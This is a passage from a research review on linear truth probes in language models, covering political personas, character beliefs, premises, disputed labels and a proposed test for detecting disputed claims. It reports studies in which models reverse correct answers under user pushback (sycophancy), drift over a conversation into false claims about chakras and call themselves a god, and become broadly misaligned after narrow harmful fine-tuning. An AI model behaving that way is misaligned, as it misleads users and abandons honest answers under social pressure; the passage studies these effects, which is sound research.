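A truth probe can pick up a political viewpoint only if the model's activations contain one. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three models to write statements as each of 552 American politicians. They trained linear probes to predict a score, derived from voting records, of how liberal or conservative each politician was. Each probe used the output of a single attention head, one of the units that perform attention within a layer. In each model, the best probe's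 predictions for held-out politicians had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with their scores.

A probe might do this by detecting what the model has learned about a named politician rather than the viewpoint the model is adopting. But the same probes predicted the political slant of news outlets when Kim and colleagues prompted the models to write as those outlets. In Llama 2 7B, the combined prediction of the 32 best attention heads had a correlation of 0.80 with established ratings of the outlets. Steering these heads made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative.

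Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the persona experiment, also has a direction of this kind. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18, the probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945. Some of this separation probably reflects topics and catchphrases, but steering along the direction also changed the model's positions. Given the prompt "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", the model described a study showing benefits for about 41 million workers when steered towards the Democrats, and one showing a cost of $1,200 a year for the average family when steered towards the Republicans.

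Steering did not always produce the expected position. When Tam steered the model towards the Republicans on repealing Obamacare, it still argued against repeal, citing medical associations. The direction may therefore represent partisan style and sources as well as positions.

### Four explanations of a truth score

A truth probe's reading for a disputed claim could reflect the evidence, the model's default opinion, the viewpoint the model has adopted, or an association between one party and truth. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

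| What the probe detects | Readings without a persona | Effect of changing the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Match the evidence where it settles the claim | None |
| The model's default opinion | Match the side the model picks when forced | None, if the opinion persists under the persona |
| The adopted viewpoint | Match the assistant's usual answers | Readings follow what the persona would say |
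| A partisan association | Favour claims that sound like one party's | Readings favour claims that sound like the persona's party |

Truth alone cannot explain Kozlowski and colleagues' results, because telling a model to respond as a conservative does not change the evidence. Truth may still contribute, since ordinary facts kept their classifications under both personas and many conservative claims were still classified as false under the conservative persona.

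If the model's default opinion stays fixed across personas, it can't fully explain the truth probes' readings either, because those readings changed with the persona. Pradhan and colleagues found evidence that a model can represent the side it would choose even while it writes in favour of the other. But they did not use political personas, which might change the choice itself. If the choice stays the same, the model must represent it at least partly along directions other than the one the truth probes use.

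The persona results are best explained by the probes tracking the viewpoint the model has adopted. The readings moved towards the persona's side and broadly matched the model's answers, including its tendency not to deny climate change. This also explains why ordinary statements did not reveal the problem, since liberals and conservatives agree about who directed *2001*. Some of Jayabahu's probes failed in the same way when the true answer differed from the prescribed one.

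Tests with historical personas are evidence against the simple explanation that a truth probe follows whatever viewpoint the model adopts. Darwin accepted the aether, so such a probe should have scored it as true when the model was prompted to take on his persona. The prompt lowered the scores of beliefs like this less than those of other falsehoods, but the probe still did not score them as true. A viewpoint may have more influence where the model's training text leaves a question open, or where the probe uses activations from just before the answer. Scoring the same disputed claims both at that token and at the one used in the persona tests would help separate these possibilities.

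Distinguishing an adopted viewpoint from a partisan association is harder, because in most of Kozlowski and colleagues' claims the position and its political connotations go together. Changing a claim's wording could separate them. For example, the US federal estate tax applies to fewer than 1% of estates, and its opponents call it the "death tax". The fact is the same under either name, so a probe that detects truth, or whether a persona accepts the fact, should give about the same reading for both versions. A probe that relies on partisan associations would give different readings, and the difference should reverse for a persona with the opposite politics.

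These explanations can also be true together, because a probe may respond to a mixture of features that differs between topics, as it seems to in Fulay and colleagues' models. A claim about climate change could then get a high reading mostly because of the evidence for it, while a claim about labour unions gets an equally high reading mostly because of its political associations.

### Confident readings of disputed claims

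One would expect a reading of 98% for a fact as settled as Riga's location. With the linear probe, about half of the liberal claims scored at least that high under the liberal persona, but most of the same claims scored below 50% under the conservative persona. A confident reading is therefore no sign that a claim is settled. Leaving out the persona does not solve this problem, because the model then answers as its default assistant, which has its own leanings.

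The change between personas may say more about a dispute than either reading does. For a given claim, one could calculate:

persona gap = |reading under the liberal persona − reading under the conservative persona|

The gap should be close to zero for the statement about Riga and large for many claims about abortion, and researchers could calculate it without deciding which side is right. Kozlowski and colleagues did not test whether the gap can detect disputes. It would probably miss some public disputes, such as the one over human-caused warming, if the conservative persona still treats the scientific view as true. It would also miss disputes that do not follow party lines. For example, physicists disagree about what causes superconductivity in copper compounds, but there is no reason to expect a gap between the liberal and conservative personas on that question.

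## Truth relative to a speaker, a role or a conversation

A political persona can change a truth probe's readings, so the readings may depend on who is supposed to be speaking. "Riga is in Estonia" is false, but "Anna says that Riga is in Estonia" is true if Anna says so, and "In Anna's novel, Riga is in Estonia" is true if the novel puts it there. To predict text well, a model has to distinguish where Riga is from where Anna or her novel places it. If Anna believes that Riga is in Estonia, she may pack an Estonian phrase book for her trip, but the people she meets there will still speak Latvian.

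A role is harder to recognise than a report or a novel because no introductory words mark it. A model told to answer as Anna writes "Riga is in Estonia", and the sentence alone does not show whether the model is asserting the claim or playing a part.

Researchers disagree about how to label fiction. Ying and colleagues count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, while *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) labels statements about fictional places, medicines and words as neither true nor false. Bao and colleagues use "factuality" for agreement with the real world and let "contextual truthfulness" include fiction. Models also confuse whether a claim is true with whether someone believes it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) studies models that, when asked only whether a user believes something, check whether the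 belief is correct instead.

### Decoding what a character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested whether a model's activations distinguish a character's belief from the facts of a story. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers ended each version with a statement about the pitcher, which gives four cases:

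| Does Noor see the swap? | The pitcher contains | True in the story | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

Linear probes were trained on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Many of the probes predicted whether a statement was true in a story. Most predicted whether a character believed it no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

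A probe that used only a weighted sum of two features, one for what the pitcher contains and one for whether Noor saw the swap, could get at most three of the four cases right. That is 75%, which is short of 80%, so the better heads seem to combine the two features into something closer to Noor's belief.

Zhu and colleagues then steered two models along a direction for false statements that the character believes. When the character had missed the change, Mistral's accuracy on questions about the character's belief rose from 33% to 66%. When the character had seen it, accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy shifted in the same way, but the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering may mostly have made DeepSeek-7B more likely to attribute a false belief to the character, whether or not the character had one. *Agentic Large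 Language Models* (2026) describes further evidence that representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt, while representations of the story's facts are fairly stable.

Models may use many of the same internal mechanisms for facts as for beliefs they attribute to people. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked for a small part of the activation that they could copy from one prompt to another to change the colour in the answer. The part that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 89 to 95% of the effect. A different part, found at the question, determined whether the model answered with the believed colour or the real one, so the stored colour itself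 did not indicate which it was.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) extended this to paintings, dreams, films, hypothetical situations and reported speech in a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. In three small models, what they learned from one of these contexts gave them considerable control over the others. If models handle facts from their training in the same way, a truth probe's reading would depend partly on which context the prompt selected. However, these experiments used arbitrary colours that the prompt supplied.

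*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that some attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B respond to a mismatch between a belief and the world. Many of the same heads respond when a photograph is out of date, or when a copied variable in a Python program no longer matches the original. Steering with a direction from photograph prompts changed answers about beliefs slightly more than steering with a direction from belief prompts did. Because the heads also respond to outdated photographs, their activity doesn't show that people disagree. The prompts also stated the facts, which no prompt can reliably do for an open question.

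### Premises that change a truth score

People who dispute a claim usually give reasons, and those reasons can change how a probe scores the claims that follow. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured this with school science questions. One question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt first gives premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and labels them correct or incorrect. It then proposes an answer, which the probe scores.

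The table gives average readings for a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B, which the researchers had trained without any premises.

| Premises in the prompt | Answer that the premises support | Answer that they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The readings fall between what we would expect from a model that accepted the prompt's claims and one that relied on its own knowledge of New York. The first should treat the supported answer as less likely to be true than usual when the prompt calls the premises incorrect. For the second, that label should make no difference. In OLMo-7B, another small open model, the later layers of the instruction-tuned version depended more on the prompt's assertions than those of the base version.

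When Schouten and colleagues steered premises towards "false" in Llama-2-13B, the probe readings fell by about ten percentage points for answers that the premises supported and rose for answers that they contradicted. The probes therefore seem to detect something that the model uses when it draws conclusions from a text.

But text with no bearing on the question also changed the readings. For the probe in the table, unrelated premises changed the reading about 0.9 times as much as relevant ones did, and strings of random characters changed it about as much. Training the probe on prompts with premises reduced both figures to between 0.5 and 0.6. These figures measure the size of the change but not its direction, so irrelevant text need not favour either answer. Still, a change in the reading for the minimum-wage claim after a paragraph about a study does not by itself show that the model treated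 the study as evidence.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A long conversation can reverse a probe's readings, as Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Their main model was the assistant version of Gemma 3 27B. They started with generic yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. They gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and trained a logistic regression on the activation at the answer to predict whether that answer was correct. Because they supplied the answers, they could score ones the model would not have given.

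Their first factuality direction failed a simple check. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, and they gave two examples. Incorrect answers to new science questions then scored higher than correct ones. The direction apparently tracked the expected answer, which is normally the correct one.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, labelled according to the facts, and refitted the direction. Jayabahu used the same remedy by training on both allies and rivals. It makes the probe insensitive to one way of reversing the expected answer, but there may be other ways.

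To follow the readings through a conversation, they calculated a margin for each set of questions:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)

The table shows how this works with invented scores. Qualia are subjective experiences, and the label for both questions is "no".

| Question | Stage | Score of "No" | Score of "Yes" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
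| Can sound travel through the vacuum of space? | Before | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Can sound travel through the vacuum of space? | After | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Do you experience qualia? | Before | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Do you experience qualia? | After | −3 | −1 | −2 |

After the conversation, both answers about qualia score below zero, so the probe classifies both as incorrect. The margin between the two scores still shows that their order has reversed. The margin is useful because the scores of all answers drifted downwards in one of the real conversations.

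The researchers replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and eventually called itself a god. In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

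| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% correct | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 78% | Not reported | 0% |

In the row on consciousness, "correct" means matching the researchers' label. A "yes" contradicts that label but not an established fact. The researchers included the chakras conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

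The readings reversed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma, and there was little reliable change in the 4B version, which may have been worse at following a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Qwen3 14B, where opposite day reversed the readings again. But it matched their labels on only 52% of the consciousness questions to begin with, so they could not test it on the conversations.

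In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for.

Explicit stories changed the readings far less than the conversations did. The readings hardly changed when a user asked for science fiction and the model wrote about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one being tested. Having a claim in the prompt is therefore not enough to reverse its reading.

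### Playing a role or changing a belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations adjust to the role it is playing. This would explain why the readings change with the speaker in an argument, why a replayed script has about as much effect as a real conversation, and why a story labelled as fiction has so little. It also fits the result they got when they added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user mentioned an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier answers. The readings moved much of the way back, although the margin did not become positive.

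Alternatively, the conversation may change what the model believes. The model might treat each argument as evidence, much as Llama-2 responded to premises about New York. The two-sided argument is hard to explain this way, because after a few turns the prompt contains arguments for both sides, and a model weighing them all should not change its mind each time the speaker changes. But it may give the latest argument more weight. To rule this out, researchers could keep the whole transcript fixed and change only which speaker answers next. The probe's reading should still change if the model is role-playing, but not if the conversation has changed its beliefs.

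Researchers can also test how committed a model is to a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues challenged models on false claims the models had just made, and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims. They compared three kinds of training in Llama 3.3 70B. The first used answers written in the voice of a historical character. The second, Open Character Training, used a longer procedure to instil the character's voice and worldview. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations.

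| Training | Change in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

On this scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The rows are not fully comparable, because the misaligned model's claims concerned subjects such as historical atrocities rather than a character's outdated science. Still, they suggest that role-play and belief change may be matters of degree. When challenged, a model trained on in-character answers usually gave up the character's false beliefs, often while staying in the role, whereas one with deeper character training usually kept them.

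Truth probes detect some of this commitment. Models trained on in-character answers defended claims with low truth scores about 7% of the time and claims with high scores 27% of the time. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) similarly found that a probe's signal predicts whether a model will retract a wrong answer. Lampinen and colleagues did not apply such tests to their conversations. If Gemma defended its claims about chakras after the role had ended, or used them to answer an ordinary medical question, the role-play interpretation would be much less convincing.

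It is unclear why the conversations reversed readings when prompts to play historical characters barely moved them. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues scored an answer in the model's own turn. This difference is probably not the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn. The question format may also matter, since the truth directions of Poulis and colleagues changed when the prompt asked for a judgement. Or several turns of agreement may establish a role more firmly than an instruction does.

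Measuring the role separately from the truth score would help. Anthropic's *assistant axis* is a direction that tracks how closely a model's persona resembles the usual assistant rather than a character such as a ghost or a hermit. If the truth scores for claims about chakras reversed just as the model moved away from the assistant end, that would support the role-play explanation. But a model could argue both sides of a policy question while remaining an ordinary assistant, so this direction might miss the kind of role that matters most for disputed claims.

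### Instability as a sign of dispute

A reading that follows the speaker's side might itself indicate that people disagree about a claim. Researchers could have a model argue for the claim and then against it, and calculate:

swing = reading while arguing for the claim − reading while arguing against it

Like the persona gap, the swing can be measured without deciding whether the claim is true, but it would also apply to disputes outside party politics. The argument about machine consciousness is an encouraging example because the question is open and the readings swung widely.

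The chakras conversation is a counterexample. The evidence doesn't support the claims the model made there. Gemma initially answered most of the questions correctly, but by the end the readings had reversed and every answer was wrong. A detector based on reversals would have classified these questions as disputed, along with those about consciousness.

The stability of the generic facts also doesn't show that settled claims resist this kind of pressure, because nobody in the conversations argued against them. Lampinen and colleagues compared questions that were relevant to a conversation with questions that weren't. A test for disputes would have to compare settled and disputed claims when the arguments against them are equally strong. Gemma's readings about sound in a vacuum might also change under enough pressure, as they did on opposite day with the first direction.

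Experiments on models' answers suggest that settled claims would often fail such a test. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven frontier models with counterarguments to their answers on a standard multi-subject exam. The exam has an answer key, yet the models changed 21% to 81% of their answers, depending on the subject. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven models, with and without a line of pushback from the user. The effect was several times larger when a model was close to undecided, as a detector for disputes would require. But questions on which the model had been certain still accounted for about half of the largest totals. These studies measured answers, and readings from activations could be steadier.

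A large swing may also occur because the subject is unfamiliar to the model. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* links stable judgements to subjects that probably appeared in a model's training data. A model's reading of an obscure but undisputed fact might therefore swing more than its reading of a famous controversy. The swing also depends on the model, although the amount of human disagreement about a question does not. For example, Gemma 3 4B's readings on questions about consciousness hardly changed.

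To remove some of these effects, researchers could measure the average swing of equally familiar settled claims, after arguments of the same length and strength, and subtract it from the disputed claim's swing. If the minimum-wage claim had a swing of 0.7 and the matched claims averaged 0.6, only the remaining 0.1 could be due to the dispute. Researchers should also repeat the measurement with several prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that directions for a single concept, a model's awareness of being tested, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37 when the prompts used to find them differed in wording.

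Even the remaining difference could arise because the model is undecided, not because the claim is disputed. For example, arguments for either answer would probably change a model's answer about whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, although people don't disagree about this.

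## Training and testing probes when the labels are disputed

The persona gap and the swing would detect disputes indirectly, from changes in a truth probe's readings. A more direct approach is to train a probe on disputed claims, but someone has to label those claims first. Training fits the probe to its labels even where they are wrong, so the probe reflects the labellers' judgement.

One flaw of existing truth probes, according to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, is the assumption that researchers' labels match a model's knowledge. Their example is "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Researchers can look at a map and label this false, but a model may never have encountered Bissau. Researchers can't look up the answer to a disputed claim, so the label records whose judgement they chose to adopt. Khatun and Brown, for example, labelled all of their statements themselves. They labelled 123 controversies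 "unknown", meaning that the two of them could not determine the answer. They advise against training models on their dataset, partly because its labels are not firmly defined.

### One probe, several scores

Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements, and two groups, A and B, give opposite answers to 200 of them. A probe classifies 95% of the 800 settled statements correctly and matches group A's labels on 90% of the disputed ones:

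score by A's labels = (760 + 180) / 1,000 = 94%

score by B's labels = (760 + 20) / 1,000 = 78%

The model, its activations and the probe are the same in both calculations. Only the answer key has changed. Other answer keys give other scores:

| Answer key for the 200 disputed statements | Matches | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of a panel with six members of A and four of B | 180 | 94% |
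| Majority of a panel with four members of A and six of B | 20 | 78% |
| Experts who side with A on 150 and with B on 50 | 140 | 90% |
| None, because the researchers drop these statements | – | 95% of 800 |
| "Disputed", which a two-class probe cannot answer | 0 | 76% |

The expert row is based on the assumption that the probe's outputs differ from A's labels equally often whichever side the experts take. Replacing two members of the panel changes the score by 16 points.

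If d is the share of disputed statements and m is how often the probe matches A on them, the difference between the two groups' scores is:

difference = d × (2m − 1) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

With only 20 disputed statements among the 1,000, the difference would be 1.6 points, so a high score on a general test set can hide a strong lean toward one group. Averaging the scores under the two groups' labels hides it completely. With 200 disputed statements, the average is 86% for any probe that gets 95% of the settled statements right, whether it always sides with A or sides with each group half the time. Researchers should report accuracy on disputed statements separately, once for each group's labels.

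Similar overall scores can also hide different errors. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, and smaller models trained for the task had fairly similar overall scores. But GPT-5.6 Terra labelled too many comments about gender as sexist, including religious advice on modesty, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism.

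### What each kind of label makes a probe measure

A probe trained on majority votes predicts what most of the panel would say. The vote discards how close the result was, although the penalty used in training can preserve this information. If a share p of the annotators accept a claim and the probe's reading is r, the penalty is:

penalty = −p ln r − (1 − p) ln (1 − r)

If two of three annotators accept a claim, a majority vote sets p to 1. A reading of 0.99 then has a penalty of only 0.01, and training pushes the probe towards certainty about a claim the annotators disagreed on. A graded label, also called a soft label, sets p to 0.67. The penalty is then lowest, at 0.64, for a reading of 0.67, and rises to 1.54 for a reading of 0.99.

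Training a probe on graded labels makes it estimate the share of people who believe a claim. If 70% of people think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the probe should ideally output 0.7 for that claim, even though it is false. To measure disagreement instead, researchers can train the probe to predict p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who believe the claim. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* uses this measure, which has the same value whether 70% of people believe the claim or 70% reject it.

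Expert consensus is the best source of truth labels for claims that are settled but publicly disputed, such as human-caused warming, because the experts' agreement rests on evidence. It gives no label for the cause of superconductivity in copper compounds, because physicists have not agreed on one. On abortion, using expert labels would train the probe to predict philosophers' opinions. Even where the experts are right, the identification argument applies, so researchers cannot tell from these labels whether the probe detects truth or expert acceptance.

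Most researchers drop disputed claims from the training data. This keeps the labels reliable, but training then doesn't determine how the probe reads disputed claims. Researchers sometimes drop these claims from the test data too. In *CLIMATE-FEVER*, Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) collected climate claims with evidence for and against them, but excluded the disputed ones when they tested a fact-checking model they had trained on an earlier dataset of artificial claims.

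Keeping separate labels for each group shows who disagrees with whom. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, had separate tasks for predicting the distribution of annotators' labels and predicting how a particular annotator would label an item. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) falls between these approaches by grouping annotators who tend to agree. Training a probe on each group's labels would give one direction for what group A accepts and another for what group B accepts. The difference between the two probes' outputs would measure how much the groups disagree about a claim, but it would miss any dispute that divides both groups in the same way.

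The last option is to give disputed claims their own class. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims, adds a class for "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" because sources may legitimately disagree. But the class also covers cherry-picked claims, which can mislead by selecting convenient facts even when nobody disputes those facts. A probe trained on this class would learn some mixture of disagreement and cherry-picking.

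The disputed class in CLIMATE-FEVER has a clearer definition. Diggelmann and colleagues paired each claim with five sentences from Wikipedia, and at least two annotators judged whether each sentence supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. Claims with both supporting and refuting sentences were classed as disputed. As first published, the dataset had 1,535 claims, including 153 disputed claims and a separate class of 474 without enough evidence. That total is nearly twice the number in the version that *Consensus or Conflict?* describes.

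A probe trained on these labels would measure whether five Wikipedia sentences seem to conflict, which is related to but not the same as scientific disagreement. The labels are also noisy. Agreement among annotators was 0.334 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and one wrong verdict on a sentence can change a claim's label from supported to disputed.

A probe that must choose between "true", "false" and "disputed" can't classify a claim as both true and disputed, yet human-caused warming is both true and publicly disputed. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving each claim one label for truth, which may be "unresolved", and another for how much people disagree. They can then train a separate probe on each label.

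Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on comments with majority, graded or per-annotator labels. Graded labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgements on contested comments but made predictions worse on unanimous ones. Neither graded nor per-annotator labels produced a model that reliably identified which comments were contested.

These were text classifiers, not probes on a language model's activations. The small panels that labeled the comments may explain part of the failure. If three people are a random sample of a community that is evenly split over a comment, they will all agree a quarter of the time. If 80% of the community would give the same answer, the three will disagree 48% of the time. Many labels therefore don't reflect how contested a comment is in the wider community, and no classifier can predict the variation in labels that comes from who was on the panel.

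### Relabelling fictional and invented statements

Retraining a probe with different labels while keeping the language model fixed shows directly how much the labels matter. Dies, Maynard, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, with a method called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). They applied it to 21 open models of about 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and words.

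They first trained a token-level probe, the sAwMIL probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, to separate true statements from everything else. "Everything else" included fictional statements ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and statements about invented things ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). Next, they relabelled one of these groups as true and trained the probe again. They compared the two probes on the same held-out true statements:

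retraction rate = true statements accepted only by the first probe / all true statements accepted by the first probe

The median retraction rate across the models stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. Dies and colleagues then made the corresponding change in a prompt. They listed 100 of the relabelled statements as context and asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The median retraction rates were much higher:

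| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within their story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar statements therefore disrupted the models' answers more than familiar fictional ones did. The prompt results are not directly comparable with the probe results, because retraining a probe does not change the model's activations, whereas putting 100 strange statements in a prompt changes the activations for whatever follows.

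The retraction rate also counts changes in only one direction. Relabelling the first kind of invented statement made the probes accept 63% of the true statements they had previously rejected for cities, 52% for medicines and 60% for words, with counts pooled across all 21 models. Changes in either direction affected 4%, 9% and 15% of all true statements, respectively. The probes probably accepted more statements because more of their training statements were now labelled "true".

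The low retraction rates also depend on the kind of probe. With a difference-in-means probe, retraction rates ranged from about 30% to nearly 100%, and were highest when the researchers labelled random noise as true. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe, whose direction depends only on the average of each class.

The earlier two-number example shows how this can happen. True statements are at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1), where the second number is familiarity. With equal numbers of each, the direction for "true" against the rest is (1.5, 1). Relabelling the invented statements as true changes it to (1.5, −1), so familiarity now lowers a statement's score. An unusually familiar true statement at (1, 3) would move from well above the cut-off to below it, even though its activation is the same.

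In 6 of the 21 models, the unstable statements included some about places with competing political classifications, such as Dededo, a village in Guam, a U.S. territory. They included rare concepts in 15 models and technical terms in 12. These themes are only suggestive, because Claude Sonnet 4 proposed them from clusters of statements and the researchers then merged similar ones. They fit the concern that unfamiliarity can cause instability as easily as dispute can.

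Dies and colleagues tested the probes only on statements whose truth nobody contests, and they leave disputed claims for later work. Their low retraction rates therefore do not show that labels matter little for disputed claims. The statements they tested correspond to the 800 settled statements in the worked example. Retraining that example's probe on group B's labels could leave nearly all of its classifications of those 800 unchanged while reversing most of its classifications of the 200 disputed statements.

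### From belief to disputedness

A probe that predicts its labels may still not have found anything that works like a belief in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether it has. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs.
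- Coherence: it treats related sentences consistently. If it marks a claim as true, it should mark the negation as false and a paraphrase as true. It should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output, in the way one would expect of a belief.

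No single standard is enough to show that a probe tracks truth. Probes that were accurate on simple facts fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40 and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences. Researchers can test whether a probe's outputs are coherent without knowing the answers, but a probe that tracks some other property can be coherent too, which is why contrast-consistent search failed.

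Herrmann and Levinstein exclude debated claims, such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "humans have free will", from tests of accuracy because nobody can supply the right labels. This problem is much less serious for a disputedness probe. A survey can establish that economists disagree about Keynesian economics, even though nobody can say with confidence whether it is broadly correct, and the label is better when the disagreement is more obvious.

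The coherence requirements have to change more for a disputedness probe. Negating a claim should reverse its truth score but leave its disputedness score the same, because people who disagree about a claim also disagree about its negation. The rules for conjunctions differ too. "Riga is in Latvia and raising the minimum wage reduces employment" is as disputed as its second half. "Riga is in Peru and raising the minimum wage reduces employment" is hardly disputed, since both sides can reject it. A probe that detected only controversial words would give these two sentences similar scores.

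Uniformity would require one direction to work for disputes in economics, history and physics. A model might instead represent public and expert disagreement separately, which would require two probes. As for use, a model's representation of a dispute should affect whether the model presents several views or attributes a claim to one side.

### A proposed test

The following design is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run such a test. It would train one probe for public disagreement and one for expert disagreement, using claims like these:

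| Claim | Public disagreement | Expert disagreement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic fluctuations cause superconductivity in copper compounds | Low | High | Dispute among experts |
| Lattice vibrations cause superconductivity in mercury | Low | Low | Match for the first claim |
| Humans are the main cause of recent global warming | High | Low | Dispute among the public |
| The Sun is the main source of energy for the Earth's climate | Low | Low | Match for the warming claim |
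| The number of stars in the Milky Way is even | Low | Low | Control for missing evidence |
| Mazsalaca is in Latvia | Low | Low | Control for unfamiliarity |

Surveys would supply the public labels. With about 100 respondents per claim, the margin of error for an evenly split claim would be 10 percentage points, about half the margin with the 23 or so raters per statement in the common-sense study. Expert surveys or counts of papers for and against a claim would supply the other labels. Both sets of labels should predate the model's training cutoff, since a model cannot represent a dispute that began later.

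Researchers could match claims for familiarity with a measure from Dies and colleagues, who averaged the probability that a model assigned to the tokens naming a statement's main subjects. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.24 for true city statements, 0.23 for false ones and 0.02 for ones with invented names. The measure thus separated real names from invented ones but hardly depended on whether a statement was true.

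Matching for wording is just as important. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested fact-checking models on climate claims from social media. The best model was given only the claims, without evidence, and was about 62% accurate. Usmanova and colleagues suggest that some of the labels could be predicted from the claims' wording. A disputedness probe should therefore be more accurate than a simple classifier given only the words of each claim.

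If a linear probe could separate disputed claims from both accepted and rejected ones on matched claims, this would show that the model's activations contain more than how much support a claim has. Suppose they contained only that, with rejected claims at −1, evenly disputed ones at 0 and accepted ones at 1. No single cut-off would separate the disputed claims from both other groups. The probe would also need a signal that was high for disputed claims and low for both accepted and rejected ones.

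The negation test would then check whether the score depends on which side a claim takes. For each claim and its negation, researchers could calculate:

shared part = (score for the claim + score for the negation) / 2

reversing part = (score for the claim − score for the negation) / 2

A probe's scores for a claim and its negation can be split into a shared part, which is their average, and a reversing part, which is half their difference. A truth probe that gives a claim 3 and its negation −3 has a shared part of 0 and a reversing part of 3. If a disputedness probe gives the minimum-wage claim 2.5 and its negation 1.5, the shared part is 2 and the reversing part is 0.5. A large reversing part would suggest that the disputedness probe has picked up truth or one side's opinion. A small one is necessary but not enough to show that the probe detects disputedness, because a claim and its negation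 also share a topic and are similarly familiar. Only a comparison with claims matched on topic and familiarity can rule out those explanations.

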